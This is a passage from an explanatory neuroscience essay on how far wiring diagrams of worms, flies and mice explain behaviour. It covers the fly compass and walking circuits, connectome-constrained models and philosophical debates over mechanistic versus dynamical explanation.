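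In a large enough network, the wiring may hardly restrict the behaviour. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* that a recurrent network with fixed random connections can, with the right biases, imitate almost any smooth process for a limited time. In the proof, the biases switch off most of the neurons and leave a smaller network that imitates the process. This requires an enormous number of neurons, so the theorem does not show that the worm's 302 neurons could imitate any such process. But neuromodulators, which can change a crab's rhythms without changing its wiring, can act much like a change in bias, and so can signals from other brain areas.

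Recording some of the neurons removes much of the ambiguity. In the circuit of two neurons, a researcher who sees the first one fire at 3 can work out that the second fires at 1. In a larger network, the researcher adjusts the student to reduce the error

E = (1/M) × Σ (rᵢ of teacher − rᵢ of student)²

where the sum covers the M recorded neurons and the error is averaged over time. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a student fitted to a small number of neurons could predict the activity of the others well above chance. When the student did not have the teacher's connections, it could not.

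The number of neurons needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning how many independent patterns combine to produce it, and does not depend on the size of the network. In the simplest case, the input to every neuron is a multiple of one shared signal κ:

xᵢ = mᵢ × κ

If the connectome determines each neuron's multiple m of a shared signal κ, measuring the input to one neuron is enough to calculate the input to every other neuron. For example, if a neuron with m = 2 has an input of 6, then κ is 3, and a neuron with m = 5 has an input of 15. With ten shared signals, ten well-chosen neurons would be enough. They would make up about 3% of a network of 302 neurons but 0.01% of a network of 100,000, so the fraction of neurons that must be measured is not the same for every nervous system.

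Real recordings would require more neurons than this because they are noisy. The firing rate of an unrecorded neuron also depends on its own gain and bias, which a researcher can estimate only from its effects on other cells. The theory helps researchers choose which neurons to record first. However, the teachers were simulations, and the student was given their exact connections. A real worm also has neuropeptide signals that are missing from J, and a student without them might fit the recorded neurons for the wrong reasons.

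### What better measurements could fix

Much of the worm's resistance to explanation comes from missing measurements. A connectome leaves out the signs and strengths of many synapses, the properties of the cells, and the signals that bypass synapses, all of which researchers can measure or estimate. The best evidence that this would help is that the connectome predicted responses badly in Randi and colleagues' study but did well once Creamer and colleagues estimated synaptic strengths from recordings. The two results are not directly comparable, because the two groups measured agreement differently and made different assumptions about how neurons behave.

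Randi and colleagues found that responses between the same pair of neurons could vary across trials and animals, sometimes changing from excitation to inhibition. Some of this is noise, but hunger, arousal and recent experience probably also change which connections are active. If so, a worm has several functional maps, and an average over 113 animals may not describe any one of them. Researchers would have to measure the worm's internal state along with its neurons. They would also have to activate several neurons at once, because activating one at a time, like lesioning one at a time, can miss joint effects.

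Some limits on prediction may also remain even with the best realistic measurements. *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (2024) deals with simulated networks whose connections can be recovered from recordings. If the activity is chaotic, tiny errors in the recovered connections grow until the prediction fails. An error of one part in a million that doubles at each step becomes as large as the signal itself after about 20 steps. Researchers could still understand how such a network works, just as meteorologists understand storms that they cannot forecast a month ahead.

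These findings are compatible with the worm having separable parts. Its neurons have identifiable roles in several behaviours, and its signalling network divides into modules that make biological sense. But researchers still lack an account of how the parts work together. Creamer and colleagues' model contains a number for every synapse, but those numbers don't explain why a worm turns round. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, told The Transmitter that researchers still can't see where the causal effects in the model come from. He suggested testing it on one part of the connectome, such as the sensory system, where they already understand some of the pathways.

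## What have the wiring diagrams of flies and mice explained?

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet its wiring has helped explain more of its behaviour than the worm's has. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Janelia Research Campus's *Male CNS Connectome* maps one male's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

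A map that includes the nerve cord lets researchers trace routes from the brain to the muscles. Cheong, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, found that these routes are modular. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) describes another map of the brain and nerve cord. The researchers who made it concluded that many behaviours depend on local circuits in the body parts involved rather than on a central hub in the brain. But clusters of wiring were a poor guide to function in the worm. The best evidence from the fly comes from circuits where researchers compared the wiring with recordings or tested it by changing the activity of particular cells.

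### A compass made of neurons

A fly keeps track of which way it is facing. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from neurons that form a ring in the middle of the brain while flies walked on a floating ball. At any moment one part of the ring was active, and this bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, much like a compass needle. It kept following the fly's turns in the dark, though it gradually drifted.

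Theorists had proposed a circuit like this twenty years earlier to explain how rats keep their sense of direction. In their model, called a ring attractor, neurons excite their neighbours on the ring, and inhibition spreads to the whole ring. The excitation sustains the bump without outside input, and the inhibition prevents a second bump. Two further sets of neurons move the bump. Each set receives a copy of it and sends the copy back to the ring shifted by one step, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

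In a simplified example, a ring has eight positions, 45 degrees apart, and the bump of activity is at position 3. One set of shifting neurons excites position 4 and the other excites position 2. While the fly walks straight ahead, the two sets are equally active and the bump stays where it is. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active and pushes the bump to the next position. The circuit therefore tracks the fly's heading by adding up its turns.

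Several groups tested this account in flies. Sung Soo Kim and colleagues (2017) used light to activate a different part of the ring. The old bump disappeared, and the circuit maintained the new one and moved it normally. That year, Jonathan Green and colleagues identified the two sets of shifting neurons. Stimulating these neurons moved the bump as predicted, and blocking them kept the bump from following the fly's heading properly in the dark. Electron-microscope maps later confirmed that the shifting neurons connect to the ring with the required offset.

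The compass also matters for behaviour. In 2018 Ysabel Giraldo and colleagues silenced the ring's neurons in flies that were steering by an artificial sun. Normal flies can hold a course at any angle to the sun, but these flies mostly headed straight towards it.

This is a full mechanism, with parts, activities and organisation, although no single neuron holds the fly's heading. Some details remain open. *Accelerating with FlyBrainLab the discovery of the functional logic* compares three published models of the circuit that include different sets of neurons, and one of the models leaves out an entire class of cells. Researchers studying the circuit already had a theory of what it might be computing, so they knew what kind of wiring to look for. Jonas and Kording chose to do without this advantage when they studied the 6502 chip.

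### Predicting the responses of visual neurons

Researchers seldom have such a precise theory in advance. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues asked how much of the neural activity in the fly's motion-detecting circuits they could predict from the wiring and a general idea of what the circuits are for.

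Detecting motion requires comparing signals from different places at different times. In a simple scheme, a cell receives signals from two neighbouring points, A and B, and the signal from A takes 50 milliseconds longer to arrive. If a bright edge takes 50 milliseconds to move from A to B, the two signals arrive together and the cell responds strongly. If the edge moves from B to A, they arrive 100 milliseconds apart and the cell responds weakly.

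Lappalainen and colleagues did not build any such scheme into their model. They simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected them according to the wiring maps, and took the sign of each connection from data on the chemicals and receptors that each cell type uses. They did not know how quickly each type reacts, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. They assumed that cells of the same type share these values, which left 734 unknown numbers. Without the wiring, there would have been more than a million.

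They set these numbers by training the model to estimate the motion in video clips. A second, smaller network decoded the motion using the simulated neurons' activity at only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from real flies.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had already shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming light. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges, that T5 cells detect the motion of dark edges, and that the cells feeding into them do not respond more to any one direction of motion.

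In a control experiment, Lappalainen and colleagues gave the unknown numbers random values instead of training them. The model still predicted preferences for brighter or dimmer light well, but it predicted direction preferences poorly. This makes sense because each inhibitory connection reverses a signal, so a cell's preference for light or dark depends largely on how many reversals lie between it and the eye. That number can be worked out from the wiring and the signs. A cell's preference for a direction depends on timing, which the model had to learn from the task. Models that learned the task but were given only the connections between cell types, not between individual cells, also made poor predictions.

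The 50 trained versions had different parameter values, another case of degeneracy. According to Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, a network's wiring and task often don't determine its activity, so the method may not work as well elsewhere. Lappalainen and colleagues found, though, that it is more likely to succeed when neurons connect sparsely. The method also requires researchers to know the task. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection because decades of experiments had shown that this part of the brain performs it.

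Sometimes the wiring suggests what a cell does. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, studied the connections of six other cell types in the fly's visual system and predicted that they signal the orientation of edges and lines, like the cells Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. Experimenters can test this prediction by recording from the cells.

### From the taste of sugar to a movement

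*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates almost an entire fly brain without any training. Each of the model's 127,400 neurons adds up its inputs, spikes when the total reaches a threshold, and starts again. All the neurons follow the same rule and differ only in their connections. The researchers took every value from earlier work except the size of a single synapse's effect on the next neuron.

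When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the tube. In Shiu and colleagues' simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire every time. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the real wiring.

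They then tested 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding area. In the simulation they activated each type and noted whether MN9 fired. In living flies they activated the same type with light and watched the proboscis.

| Prediction of the model | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 does not fire | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. That figure slightly overstates its skill, because predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them. The model's "yes" predictions, in the first row, are more impressive. Ten of those 11 types made flies extend the proboscis. Only 14 of the 106 types did, so 11 chosen at random would have included one or two of them.

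The model was less good at identifying neurons that flies need for feeding. Earlier experiments had found five types that a fly needs in order to respond to sugar. Silencing three of them in the simulation reduced MN9's firing by more than a fifth, and silencing a fourth reduced it slightly.

Some of the model's failures have likely explanations. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which in turn inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. In a living fly, Scapula may be active most of the time, so that inhibiting it lets the proboscis extend. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has no activity in Scapula to suppress. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disrupted a gene that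 Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. As in the worm, the map of synapses leaves out a signal that affects behavior.

The researchers also tested the model on another behaviour, how a fly cleans its antennae. In the model, stimulating the neurons that sense touch on the antennae activated a small set of neurons that experimenters had already linked to this grooming. The Transmitter's *Fly taste connectome traces paths from sensation to action* (2026) reports on a newer map that gives researchers many more hypotheses about feeding to test.

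Both behaviours are short responses to a clear signal, and the model starts with no neurons firing. The model is less likely to work for behaviour that depends on hunger, memory or what the fly was already doing.

### Searching the nerve cord for a rhythm

Many animals can walk without any input from the brain, so their nerve cords must contain central pattern generators (CPGs) for walking. Until recently, nobody had identified the neurons that make up these generators in any animal. In The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), the neurobiologist John Tuthill says that textbooks "just draw a circle and write CPG in it".

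Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and their group set out to find the circuit by simulation. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, by Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, describes the work. It appeared in *Nature* in October 2026, after a preprint. The group modelled the part of a male fly's nerve cord that controls the front legs. The model has 4,604 neurons, including 1,318 descending neurons that carry commands from the brain and 144 motor neurons that drive leg muscles. The firing rates follow an equation much like the one for Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's networks. The strength of each connection depends on its number of synapses and is negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. Each neuron also has its own gain, threshold, maximum rate and time constant τ, which sets how slowly it reacts. Unlike the crab's pacemaker, no neuron in the model can produce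 bursts by itself.

Nobody has measured most of these properties, so the researchers repeated each simulation many times, each time drawing new values at random from plausible ranges. They did not train the network. If a rhythm appears in most of the runs, it probably comes from the wiring rather than from a particular choice of values.

The researchers activated 933 excitatory descending neurons one at a time, with a steady input, and scored from 0 to 1 how rhythmically the leg motor neurons responded. Only 37 scored above 0.5. DNg100, which experimenters already knew could make even a headless fly walk, was among the highest scorers. The rhythm also appeared in a model built from a female's nerve cord, and it persisted when the synapse counts were randomly changed by up to about 10%, roughly the margin of error in the maps.

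DNg100 connects to more than 1,400 cells, and tracing its connections by eye would not have revealed which ones produce the rhythm, so Pugliese and colleagues pruned the model. At each step they silenced one interneuron, usually one with low activity. They deleted it permanently if the leg rhythm continued and restored it if the rhythm stopped. They repeated this until they could not remove another neuron without losing the rhythm.

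They repeated the procedure 1,024 times, and 62% of the runs ended with the same three neurons. Two of them, E1 and E2, are excitatory, and the third, I1, is inhibitory. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2 through 539 synapses. E2 excites I1, and I1 inhibits both E1 and E2. As E1 and E2 stop firing, I1 loses its input and stops firing too. DNg100 can then excite E1 again, and the cycle repeats.

A simplified version of this loop shows why the steady command becomes a rhythm. Suppose E1 excites E2, E2 excites I1, I1 inhibits E1, and all three react equally slowly. Each neuron's activity lags behind its input. At one particular frequency the lag is a sixth of a cycle, so the three neurons together delay the signal by half a cycle. Inhibition turns the signal upside down, which is equivalent to another half cycle. The signal therefore arrives back at E1 exactly in step with itself and can keep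 going. The frequency is

f = √3 ÷ (2π × τ)

which is about 14 cycles per second if τ is 20 milliseconds. Each neuron also halves the signal at this frequency, so the strengths of the three connections, multiplied together, must be at least 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to sustain the rhythm.

Real flies take about 7 to 15 steps per second, and the full model's rhythm fell roughly in that range. But the formula shows that this match depends on τ, which the researchers drew from a range they considered realistic. The match is encouraging because realistic values produced it, but it is not a strong test of the circuit.

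The circuit's shape is also less surprising than it looks. In a network of simple units like these, the smallest circuit that can produce a rhythm has one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron, and the excitatory one must excite itself. Fly neurons rarely excite themselves, so the next smallest option is two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron. A procedure that keeps deleting neurons until the rhythm is about to fail would tend to find a circuit of this kind wherever one exists. The more telling results are that E1 and E2 remained in nearly every run, in both the male and the female, and that the same three types of neuron appear in the circuits for all six legs.

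In the full model, silencing E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over. In the female's nerve cord, most runs ended with four neurons, including E1, E2 and an inhibitory cell other than I1. The circuit needs strong inhibition, but it does not seem to matter which cell provides it.

### Which predictions were tested in flies?

Pugliese and colleagues tested two predictions in headless flies by activating descending neurons with light. In the full model, a stronger input to DNg100 made the rhythm faster, and in seven flies a brighter light produced faster walking and more frequent steps. The model also predicted that DNb08, a type of descending neuron whose function nobody had studied, would move the legs rhythmically. In ten flies it did, although the movements looked more like the searching or flailing of an insect whose feet no longer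 touch the ground. Pruning the model downstream of DNb08 most often left a circuit of five neurons, including E1 and E2.

These experiments support the model's account of which commands produce rhythms, but they do not show that E1, E2 and I1 generate those rhythms. The researchers say in the preprint they need new genetic lines of flies to silence those neurons selectively. They also need electrical recordings to find out whether the cells can fire in bursts on their own. If they can, the real circuit may work more like the crab's pacemaker than like the loop in the model.

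The model gave realistic timing to two opposing muscles that swing a front leg forwards and backwards, but some other muscles that a fly probably uses to walk stayed silent or were active without a rhythm. These included the main tibia flexors, which bend the leg. The left and right legs did not coordinate, so the model could not produce the usual insect gait, in which three legs move together while the other three support the body. A stronger command sped up the full model but not the three-neuron circuit, so speed control must involve some of the neurons that the pruning removed.

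Salil Bidaye's group (Sapkal et al., preprint) started instead with behaviour. They took descending neurons that make headless flies walk forwards, walk backwards or stop, and traced their connections into the nerve cord. According to The Transmitter, these routes converge on five neurons in each leg's circuit. One of the five also belongs to Pugliese and colleagues' three-neuron circuit, and two belong to the five-neuron circuit below DNb08. The group also found that the circuit sends signals to neurons that inhibit its counterpart on the opposite side. This could explain how left and right legs alternate, which the simulation failed to reproduce.

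They also tested how much walking depends on sensation. They placed headless flies on normal and slippery surfaces, hung them in the air, or cut their legs off halfway along. Activating any of three types of descending neuron produced walking movements in all these conditions, so the basic rhythm does not need normal feedback from the legs. For two of the three types, however, flies needed that feedback to coordinate all six legs.

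The partial agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different methods. But each found neurons that the other missed, and neither knows exactly why. Ronald Calabrese, a biologist at Emory University who was not involved in either study, pointed out that Bidaye's group looked only at direct connections from the descending neurons, so it may have missed some of the circuit. Pugliese and colleagues required only a rhythm in the leg motor neurons, a standard they call permissive. It is also unclear whether the findings apply to mammals, where some studies suggest that rhythms come from large populations of neurons rather than one dedicated circuit.

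### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In August 2026 Brunton and colleagues showed that realistic movement can be weak evidence about the wiring behind it. They connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination, which they called a "digital sphinx", until the body moved realistically. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't be the mechanism of a fly's walking.

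Training can make up for the wrong wiring by adjusting the weights that connect a network to the muscles. As with the two neurons whose gains could be swapped, the output is the same although the activity inside differs, so the wiring can't be identified from the leg movements alone. This non-identifiability gets worse as training has more parameters to adjust.

The earlier fly models are less open to this objection. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, and Pugliese and colleagues trained nothing. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 734 numbers to perform a task, but they tested the model against recordings they had not used in training. Good performance on the task alone would not have shown that the model's neurons behaved like a fly's.

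The objection applies fully to the videos that spread online in 2026, in which fly connectomes appeared to play games such as Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not involve a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber version acknowledged that it had learned a single track and did not work on others. In other demonstrations, programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and that controller could probably have learned the game even if the connectome had been wired differently.

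*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report in the Chinese press, describes a more demanding test by researchers at Janelia. They connected the fly's wiring to a detailed simulated body with 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons showed activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while it walked forwards made it turn. This is better evidence than lifelike walking, as long as the researchers did not use recordings of those neurons to train the model. The next step would be to retrain the model with shuffled wiring or a worm's wiring and check whether the match disappears.

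### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped all their connections. The largest detailed map so far comes from the MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025. Researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched videos. They then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into thin slices and reconstructed about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. So for many neurons, they know both what the cell responded to and which cells it contacts.

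Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used these data to ask why some neurons connect and others do not. Two neurons can connect only if the output fibre of one passes close to the other, so the researchers compared connected pairs with pairs that came close enough but formed no synapse. Neurons that preferred similar visual features, such as the same pattern or texture, were more likely to connect, both within and between areas of the visual cortex. Preferring the same position on the screen did not make a connection more likely once the researchers accounted for how close the cells came to each other.

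The mouse's wiring also follows a second rule, which cannot be explained by looking at pairs of neurons alone. Neurons that receive signals from the same cell resemble one another more than they would if each had connected only because it resembled that cell. Artificial recurrent networks trained to classify images developed similar patterns of connection, and removing connections between similar units harmed their performance more than removing connections at random. This suggests that the rule is useful for recognising images, though it does not prove that the mouse uses it the same way.

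Inhibitory neurons connect more selectively. Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues examined 1,352 neurons in a column through all the layers of the cortex. Many inhibitory neurons targeted some types of excitatory neuron and avoided others in the same space. One group specialised in inhibiting other inhibitory neurons, as Phantom does in the fly. These results count against the idea that cortical neurons connect to whatever is nearby.

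Such rules describe which neurons are likely to connect but do not explain how the cortex produces a particular behaviour. The fly's feeding model runs from sugar on the tongue to the movement of the proboscis, whereas the mapped cubic millimetre of the mouse is about a five-hundredth of its brain and contains neither the eye nor the motor neurons. Most of the fibres that enter it come from cells outside the map. The mouse also had no task to perform. To explain how it recognises an object and acts on what it sees, researchers would have to follow the signals through many other regions and then interfere with the connections that seem to matter.

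## Can a brain be understood without dividing it into parts?

Researchers have traced signals from part to part through a fly's feeding circuit, but this may never be practical for a brain with billions of neurons. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think it is also the wrong approach. They would explain a brain by how its activity as a whole changes over time, by the overall shape of its network, or by the learning and development that produced it. Others would accept a model that accurately predicts the brain's activity.

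### Activity as a path through a space

*Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, a 2023 CCN conference session, contrasts two kinds of explanation. Sherringtonian explanations, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, describe individual neurons and their connections. Hopfieldian explanations are named after John Hopfield, whose artificial networks store memories as stable patterns of activity. They describe a space in which each point stands for a pattern of activity across a whole population of neurons. Hopfieldians accept that neurons and synapses produce these patterns, but they think an explanation of thought can leave out most of the wiring, much as an explanation of why a heated gas expands can leave out the paths of single molecules.

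Reaching movements are the best-known case. Many neurons in a monkey's motor cortex rise and fall several times during a reach, and a neuron that prefers one reach while the monkey prepares may prefer the opposite one while it moves. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, looked for a simple rule behind this. They reduced the activity of each population to its six strongest patterns and fitted an equation that allows only rotation. In two dimensions, it is

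dx₁/dt = −ω × x₂

dx₂/dt = ω × x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two patterns and ω is the speed of rotation. The first pattern pushes the second up, the second pushes the first down, and the point (x₁, x₂) moves in a circle.

This would explain why neurons change their preferences. Suppose preparing to reach left puts the population at (1, 0), preparing to reach right puts it at (−1, 0), and a neuron's firing rate is a baseline plus x₁. At first, the neuron fires more for the left reach. Half a turn later, the two points have swapped places, so it fires more for the right reach, although the rule has not changed.

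Churchland and colleagues analysed 469 single neurons from four monkeys, along with recordings from implanted electrode arrays. The monkeys waited for a signal and then reached straight to a target or, in some cases, around barriers. In the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the pattern of activity across the population rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when the reaches curved in opposite directions. One plane of rotation captured 28% of the variation in the data on average. There were usually two or three such planes, which together captured 50–70%.

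The activity of simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity did not rotate consistently, and neither did the activity of the monkeys' muscles. But rotations can produce muscle activity. Churchland and colleagues reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle, with a correlation of at least 0.97, by adding two rotations of fixed frequency. Their model also implied that a faster reach needs a larger rotation but not a quicker one, and the recordings were consistent with this.

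The rule explains how preparation can set up a movement and why single neurons are so confusing, but not what causes the rotation. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) argues that rotation appears whenever neurons reach their peak firing in a consistent order, whatever produces that order. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, found that even the activity of velocity-tuned neurons rotates if their delays vary. They then devised a stricter test, which shuffles each neuron's data between different reaches, and its results favoured the dynamical account.

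As with Eisen and Marder's nine circuits, the recordings fit several kinds of wiring that could produce the rule. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to control a simulated arm that sent them sensory feedback. The networks' activity rotated even when they had no internal feedback connections, so the loop that sustains the rotation can run through the arm. In a real monkey, feedback from the arm cannot account for about the first 150 milliseconds of rotation, because the hand has not yet moved, but the loop might still run through the spinal cord or other brain regions.

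### Rotation in the spinal cord

The traditional account of rhythmic movement uses two modules. One group of neurons bends a limb, another straightens it, and each inhibits the other so that they take turns. In 2022 Henrik Lindén, Rune Berg and colleagues challenged this account with recordings from the spinal cords of turtles. The review *Spinal cords* reports that the activity rotated instead of alternating, as the two-module account predicts it should. In *Neural Manifolds in Spinal Networks That Orchestrate Movement*, Berg adds that a walking cat can freeze at any point in its stride. A ring of activity has a point for every phase of the stride, whereas two alternating modules would let the cat stop in only two.

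Refy, Perlmutter and colleagues (2026), in *Spinal cord population activity lacks rotational dynamics during an alternating isometric task*, suspected that the movements themselves might produce the rotation. When an animal walks or scratches, muscles at several joints become active in sequence, so the activity of neurons that merely follow the muscles will trace a loop. They instead had macaques push with one wrist in one direction and then the other, holding each push for a while. They divided the variation along the strongest pattern of neural activity by the variation along the second strongest. A ratio near 1 fits a circle, and a high ratio means the activity mostly moves back and forth along a line.

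The ratio was 1.4 for motor cortex in one monkey, and 3.3 and 2.3 for the spinal cords of two others. So spinal activity doesn't have to rotate when a monkey makes alternating pushes. This doesn't show that the turtle result was an artefact, since the turtle study used a different species and a different task.

Even a clear rotation would not rule out an explanation by parts. The firing rates of the three neurons in the fly's walking circuit, E1, E2 and I1, would trace a loop if plotted against one another, but the rhythm would still come from those three neurons.

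Dynamical explanations also divide the brain, though often not into neurons. If the rule is linear, each plane of rotation runs independently of the others, as do the patterns of heat spread over Simon's cubicles. Whole regions are also useful parts. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* (Lara, Cunningham and Churchland, 2018) found that these two neighbouring areas follow different dynamics during the same reaches. The rule may also depend on the behaviour, since *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (2020) reports that the dynamics differ between moving the arm and shaping the hand.

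### Systems that may not decompose

Some philosophers go further and argue that dynamical explanations do not need parts at all. One of their favourite examples is a model that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. A person who wags both index fingers in parallel, first to the left and then to the right, can do so only up to a certain speed. Beyond it, the fingers suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. The model has one variable, φ, which is 0 degrees for mirror-image movement and 180 degrees for parallel movement:

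dφ/dt = −a × sin φ − 2b × sin 2φ

Near 180 degrees, a small deviation changes at a rate of (a − 4b) times its size. It shrinks if b is more than a quarter of a, and grows if b is less. Moving faster lowers b relative to a, so at some speed parallel movement becomes unstable. Near 0 degrees the factor is −(a + 4b), which is always negative, so mirror-image movement stays stable.

The equation has no terms for neurons or muscles. In 1990 Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey found the same kind of switch in pairs of people who swung their legs while watching each other. Only sight connected the two people, which is a good argument that the explanation does not depend on one particular mechanism.

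David Kaplan and Carl Craver replied in 2011 that the equation describes the switch without explaining it. In their view, a model explains something only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism and its mathematical relations to causal relations between those parts. The finger equation falls short of this standard because it leaves out what couples the fingers and why the coupling weakens with speed. But it explains why a gradual change in speed has a sudden effect, which a list of the neurons involved might not do.

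Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero answered Kaplan and Craver in 2013, in the paper on constraints mentioned in the first section. Silberstein and Chemero think decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation. They conclude that philosophers who favour mechanisms must either stretch that definition or accept that some explanations in neuroscience are not mechanistic.

Explanations based on the shape of a network may be one way to understand a brain without dividing it into parts. In a ring of 1,000 cells, each connected to the five nearest cells on either side, a signal needs about 50 steps on average to get from one cell to another. Replacing a few dozen of the connections with random long-range ones cuts that average by more than half, and it hardly matters which cells they join. Signals travel quickly because of the overall arrangement of connections, not because of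 what any particular cell does.

This example counts against localization, but the cells and connections are still parts, and a researcher could test the explanation by removing the long-range connections. Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism already includes organisation, so the dispute is partly about how much the word "mechanism" should cover. Silberstein and Chemero would have a stronger case if there were a system in which no choice of parts, including groups and patterns of activity, helped to predict the effect of an intervention.

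Bechtel, writing with Kaplan and with Abrahamsen, treats dynamical models as a complement to mechanisms. His example is the daily clock inside cells. A gene produces a protein, the protein builds up and shuts off the gene, and the gene starts again once the protein breaks down. Biologists can't tell from this description whether the cycle will continue or fade away, so they write equations for the concentrations and solve them. Each variable stands for a known molecule, so the model also meets Kaplan and Craver's standard. The account of reaching only partly meets it. Its variables come from real neurons, but Churchland and colleagues do not know whether the pattern of pushes in their equation matches any pattern of synapses.

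Mazviita Chirimuuta takes a different position in her 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted*. She argues that the brain is so complex that neuroscientists have to simplify it, and that they should not mistake the order in their models for the order of the brain itself. Her warning applies to neat trajectories as well as neat modules. The main plane of rotation leaves out nearly three-quarters of the variation in the motor cortex recordings.

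Part of the disagreement may come from different ideas of progress. In *Top-down and bottom-up neuroscience*, Rosas, Luppi and colleagues (2025) describe two research cultures. Bottom-up researchers simplify a problem until they can control it, as Eric Kandel did when he studied memory by observing how a sea slug gets used to repeated prodding. Top-down researchers start with the large question and accept rough answers. Rosas and colleagues consider both approaches valid and suggest that the two sides build models together. A published comment then discussed the approaches "as collections of practices", and Luppi and Rosas (2026) replied.

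People on both sides of this distinction divide the brain into parts. Network neuroscience, which Rosas and colleagues offer as a top-down success, represents the brain as nodes and connections.

### Explaining how a brain came to be

Kording, who had helped to test neuroscience's methods on the 6502 chip, later proposed looking elsewhere for understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define an artificial network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand the code, but the trained network has millions of weights, and they then knew of nobody who could explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

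Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the weights cannot be compressed into a short description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Much of what people know is even less orderly. For example, no general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A description of a brain that knows such things must therefore be very long if it is to be complete enough to work. They also reject the comparison with a gas, because gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

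They argue that the recipe for making the system can be short. It consists of the architecture, the training objective and the rule that changes the connections. They want neuroscientists to study the brain's equivalents of these.

A system can hold a great deal of information and still use it in a simple way. For example, it is easy to explain how to find a word in a dictionary, even though the dictionary's contents can't be compressed into a few rules. Chang and Tsao's formula for face cells describes how neurons respond to a face without listing the faces that a monkey knows. Lillicrap and Kording accept that trained networks may one day be understood, and that if brains are strongly modular, they might be easier to understand than artificial networks.

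The same training recipe can also produce different solutions. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models of the fly's visual system in the same way and got 50 different sets of parameters.

Brains also start from a recipe, because the genome is far too small to list their connections and must instead contain rules for growing a brain. Lillicrap and Kording put the genome's capacity at no more than 6 × 10⁹ bits. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and specifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a full list would need about 600,000 times that capacity.

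Anthony Zador and his colleagues have tried to work out what such rules could look like. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, they designed an algorithm that compresses an artificial network much as a genome might compress a brain. In their 2024 results, some networks rebuilt from a description hundreds of times smaller performed almost as well as trained ones before any further training. So weights can sometimes be compressed a great deal, but we could know a short rule for producing them without knowing what they do.

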